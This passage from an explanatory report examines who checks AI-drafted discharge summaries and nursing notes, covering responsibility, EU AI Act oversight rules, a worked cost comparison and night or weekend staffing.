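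Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute, open with a fictional nurse based on real nurses' experiences. During a night shift she tries to make sense of AI charting summaries, looks for errors and suggests corrections. Wells and Park argue that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes a mistake. In terms of the five elements, the nurse's responsibility is then unclear even if she has time to check the summaries.

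Wells and Park based these conclusions on eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses from six American states, held between April and June, and a September workshop with about 60 nurses, according to the Mexican newspaper El Financiero. All the participants belonged to the union National Nurses United. Wells and Park acknowledge that they can't tell how common the nurses' experiences are. HCA Healthcare objected that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union aren't a reasonable way to measure a tool's impact, but it was referring to Timpani, its software for scheduling nurses, and didn't address charting summaries.

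HCA is right that 16 nurses can't provide a rate, but they can describe a problem that the hospital hasn't noticed. HCA has reasons to defend software it helped to build, and the union isn't neutral either. Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* describes it as one of the earliest and most forceful labour opponents of AI at its members' workplaces, though it accepts that AI could help them. The AI Now Institute campaigns as well as doing research, and its *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio* calls its healthcare work "action-oriented".

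A psychiatric nurse in Missouri told the researchers that nobody at his hospital could change the published Timpani schedules. HCA replied that nursing leaders at its hospitals can change or override them. Both could be sincere if the leaders have a power that staff have never seen anyone use. A hospital that gives nurses the right to reject an AI draft should tell them so and check that they believe it.

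Scheduling also determines how much time nurses have for review. WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026) reports a union survey of 256 nurses who use the scheduling software Timpani, which found that Timpani made understaffed shifts more likely. Palantir, which worked on the software with HCA, has called the union's claims baseless. The survey is weak evidence because the union published it while campaigning against the software. But HCA is also the company behind Nurse Handoff, which relies on nurses to correct its drafts, so independent figures on staffing and review time at HCA hospitals would be useful.

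Other accounts are more favourable. A June 2026 survey of 465 nurses, covered in Boston 25 News' *Nearly 60% of nurses say they aren’t fully prepared for the technology*, found that 86% thought technology had improved efficiency. Nearly 60% didn't feel fully trained to use it, although most of those felt "somewhat trained". Carrington College, which commissioned the survey, benefits if nurses think they need more training.

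Fierce Healthcare's *AI won’t fix nurse burnout. Nurses will*, an industry opinion piece, reports that every AI draft at Advocate Health, an American hospital group, is reviewed and edited by the nurse who provided the care. This means the reviewer has first-hand knowledge of the care, but it doesn't guarantee that the nurse has time to check the draft.

### Who may correct and who must sign

A reviewer may be allowed to edit a summary but not to change the treatment it describes. If Mrs Hale's discharge order is for furosemide 40 mg twice a day and the draft has it once a day, the pharmacist can correct the draft to match. Deleting the diltiazem from the summary, however, would leave it on her prescription, so she would still take it and her family doctor wouldn't know. The pharmacist has to get the order changed first, and whether a pharmacist can do that alone depends on local law and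 hospital policy. In the Dublin trial, for example, pharmacists could amend prescriptions themselves.

A hospital could sort corrections by what they change:

| Correction | Example from Mrs Hale's draft | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| The draft copied the record wrongly | Sore on the right heel instead of the left | Any assigned reviewer who has the source |
| The record lacks something a reviewer saw | Confusion after dark | The nurse who saw it, with a name and time |
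| The reason for a decision is missing | Why ramipril stopped | The physician who decided, or a colleague who took part |
| The treatment may be wrong | Diltiazem with a weak heart | Someone who may change the order |

This arrangement lets reviewers fix simple mistakes without waiting. It also keeps a documentation specialist from recording a plausible guess as fact.

Whoever signs a summary takes on legal responsibility for its content. American states decide what each profession may do. Medicare, the public insurance programme that pays many American hospitals, lets a physician delegate the writing of a discharge summary to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant where state law allows, but expects the responsible physician to sign it too. Approvals from a pharmacist and a nurse therefore don't replace the physician's signature, and a physician who relies on them is still responsible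 for the whole document.

Nurses have a similar responsibility for their own notes. *AI Charting Tools Show Racial Bias and Make Errors* explains that American rules treat AI documentation tools as administrative products instead of medical devices, which leaves nurses legally responsible for verifying and co-signing the notes. Nobody has to show a regulator that a tool works before nurses take on that responsibility. Researchers at Columbia University School of Nursing want independent validation standards, and want nurses involved in governance before hospitals deploy more of these tools.

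The American Nurses Association goes further and wants nurses to be the final authority in all care decisions, according to HIT Consultant. Nurses should be able to overrule a machine about what they saw. But taken literally, the position doesn't fit a discharge summary, because a physician is responsible for the diagnosis and much of the plan.

### When the EU AI Act requires human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act comes close to requiring what a good reviewer needs, but only for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to Atiku and colleagues, the people who oversee such a system must understand what it can and can't do, stay alert to automation bias and be able to interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or interrupt it where appropriate.

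A tool becomes high-risk if it counts as a medical device and European device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale; writing clinical text is not enough on its own. Whether a tool meets these conditions depends partly on the manufacturer's stated purpose. A tool that only condenses existing notes for a physician to edit would probably not be high-risk. If it also recommended halving Mrs Hale's apixaban, it would be much more likely to count as a device that needs outside assessment. Many products will be harder to classify because a summary can influence treatment without recommending anything.

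The high-risk duties don't apply yet. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the postponed dates as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, so it applies to a summarisation tool in that category. Article 14 never applies to a tool outside that category, and the hospital has to decide for itself what its reviewers need.

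The law also can't supply all five elements. An "override" button might satisfy a requirement that the nurse be able to reject the draft, but she still needs time to find the error and some confidence that her manager will support her.

### What it costs to check one summary

Dividing the check saves money only if it saves enough of the physician's time to pay for the other reviewers. A worked example shows how much time that is.

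Pevnick and colleagues estimated that 67 minutes of pharmacists' discharge work cost $101, or about $1.50 a minute. The example assumes that a nurse costs $1 a minute and a physician $3, including benefits. The pharmacist takes five minutes to check the medication list, the median extra time at Austin Health. A physician who checks the draft alone takes 13 minutes, the time residents had for one text in the NYU Langone study. The example also assumes that the nurse takes four minutes and that the physician's shorter read takes six.

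| | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| **One physician checks everything** | **13** | **$39.00** |
| Pharmacist checks the medications | 5 | $7.50 |
| Nurse checks the nursing content | 4 | $4.00 |
| Physician reads the corrected draft | 6 | $18.00 |
| **Divided check, total** | **15** | **$29.50** |

The divided check takes two minutes more of staff time but costs $9.50 less. The pharmacist and nurse together cost $11.50, which would buy just under four minutes of the physician's time. The longest final read that still saves money is therefore:

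Physician's full check − (cost of the other reviewers ÷ physician's cost per minute) = 13 − (11.50 ÷ 3) = about 9.2 minutes

If the physician doesn't quite trust the other reviewers and takes ten minutes, the division costs more than the single check.

Questions between reviewers can also use up the savings. A two-minute conversation about why ramipril was stopped costs $6 of the physician's time and $3 of the pharmacist's, leaving a saving of 50 cents. Good ward notes may therefore save more money than faster reviewers.

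The five-minute estimate for the pharmacist is optimistic too, because Austin Health's pharmacists had already reconciled the prescription as part of their normal work. If the final read takes six minutes, dividing the check stops saving money once the pharmacist needs more than about 11 minutes. If a hospital had to pay for the full 67-minute service, it would cost $101, more than twice as much as the physician's entire check. The hospital might still want the service for its patients' sake, but it would not be a cheaper way to check AI drafts.

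The result also depends on who normally does the check, which in many teaching hospitals is a junior doctor. If a junior doctor's time costs the same as a pharmacist's, a 13-minute check costs $19.50 and a divided check costs $20.50.

Dividing the work may still be worth paying for even if the physician spends the full 13 minutes on the check. The total would then rise to $50.50, which is $11.50 more than the physician alone. In the earlier invented example, adding the pharmacist and nurse to a full physician check reduced the errors left in each draft from 1.20 to 0.51. On those figures, the hospital would pay about $17 for each additional error removed, which seems cheap if many of the errors are wrong doses but expensive if most are wrong dates.

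These costs represent time, and a hospital with salaried physicians won't spend less because each of them saves seven minutes. It benefits only from what they do with those minutes. One commenter in the Reddit threads predicted that administrators would respond to any time saved by AI with a larger caseload, and another predicted that managers would expect faster work even though clinicians still had to check everything. None of the threads contains a first-hand account of either happening. Still, if physicians spend the seven minutes on another patient, they can't also spend them on a more careful final read.

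Nurses have even less time to spare. Epic claims that its tool for end-of-shift notes saves about a minute per note, which adds up to 8–10 minutes over a 12-hour shift for some nurses. Two four-minute checks of discharge summaries would use most or all of that. The Taipei nurses completed a whole handoff document in one to two and a half minutes on average, so a hospital that wants nurses to spend four minutes on a check probably has to schedule time for it.

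### Nights and weekends

Reviewers who work only office hours can't cover every discharge. Even the Alfred Hospital, which had pharmacists on duty daily, limited its trial to daytime discharges.

If the hospital brought in a pharmacist just for the weekend, it would have to pay for the whole shift, which costs $720 for eight hours at $1.50 a minute. With the nurse's check and the physician's six-minute read included, the hospital can spend at most $17 per summary on the pharmacist before the single physician becomes cheaper. To stay within that limit, it would need at least 43 discharges during the shift. With 12 discharges, the pharmacist would cost $60 per summary. The cost would fall to a few dollars again if the pharmacist had other useful work for the rest of the shift, as most would.

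Checks of handoff notes are easier to staff, because a nurse who knows the patient is present at every change of shift. At night, though, the nurse may have trouble getting a question answered. The on-call physician has the authority to correct the note, but may be responsible for several wards and may never have met Mrs Hale, and so may not know enough to correct it. If the question can wait, the nurse could put it in the handoff for the morning team. If it can't, such as whether a patient has received a blood thinner, the on-call physician needs access to the full record and not only the AI draft.

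When no pharmacist is available at discharge, a hospital could have the physician check the medications and note in the summary that no pharmacist has reviewed them. A pharmacist would then check the list the next working day and send any correction to the family doctor. Somebody would also have to ring Mrs Hale, who might already have taken the wrong tablets.
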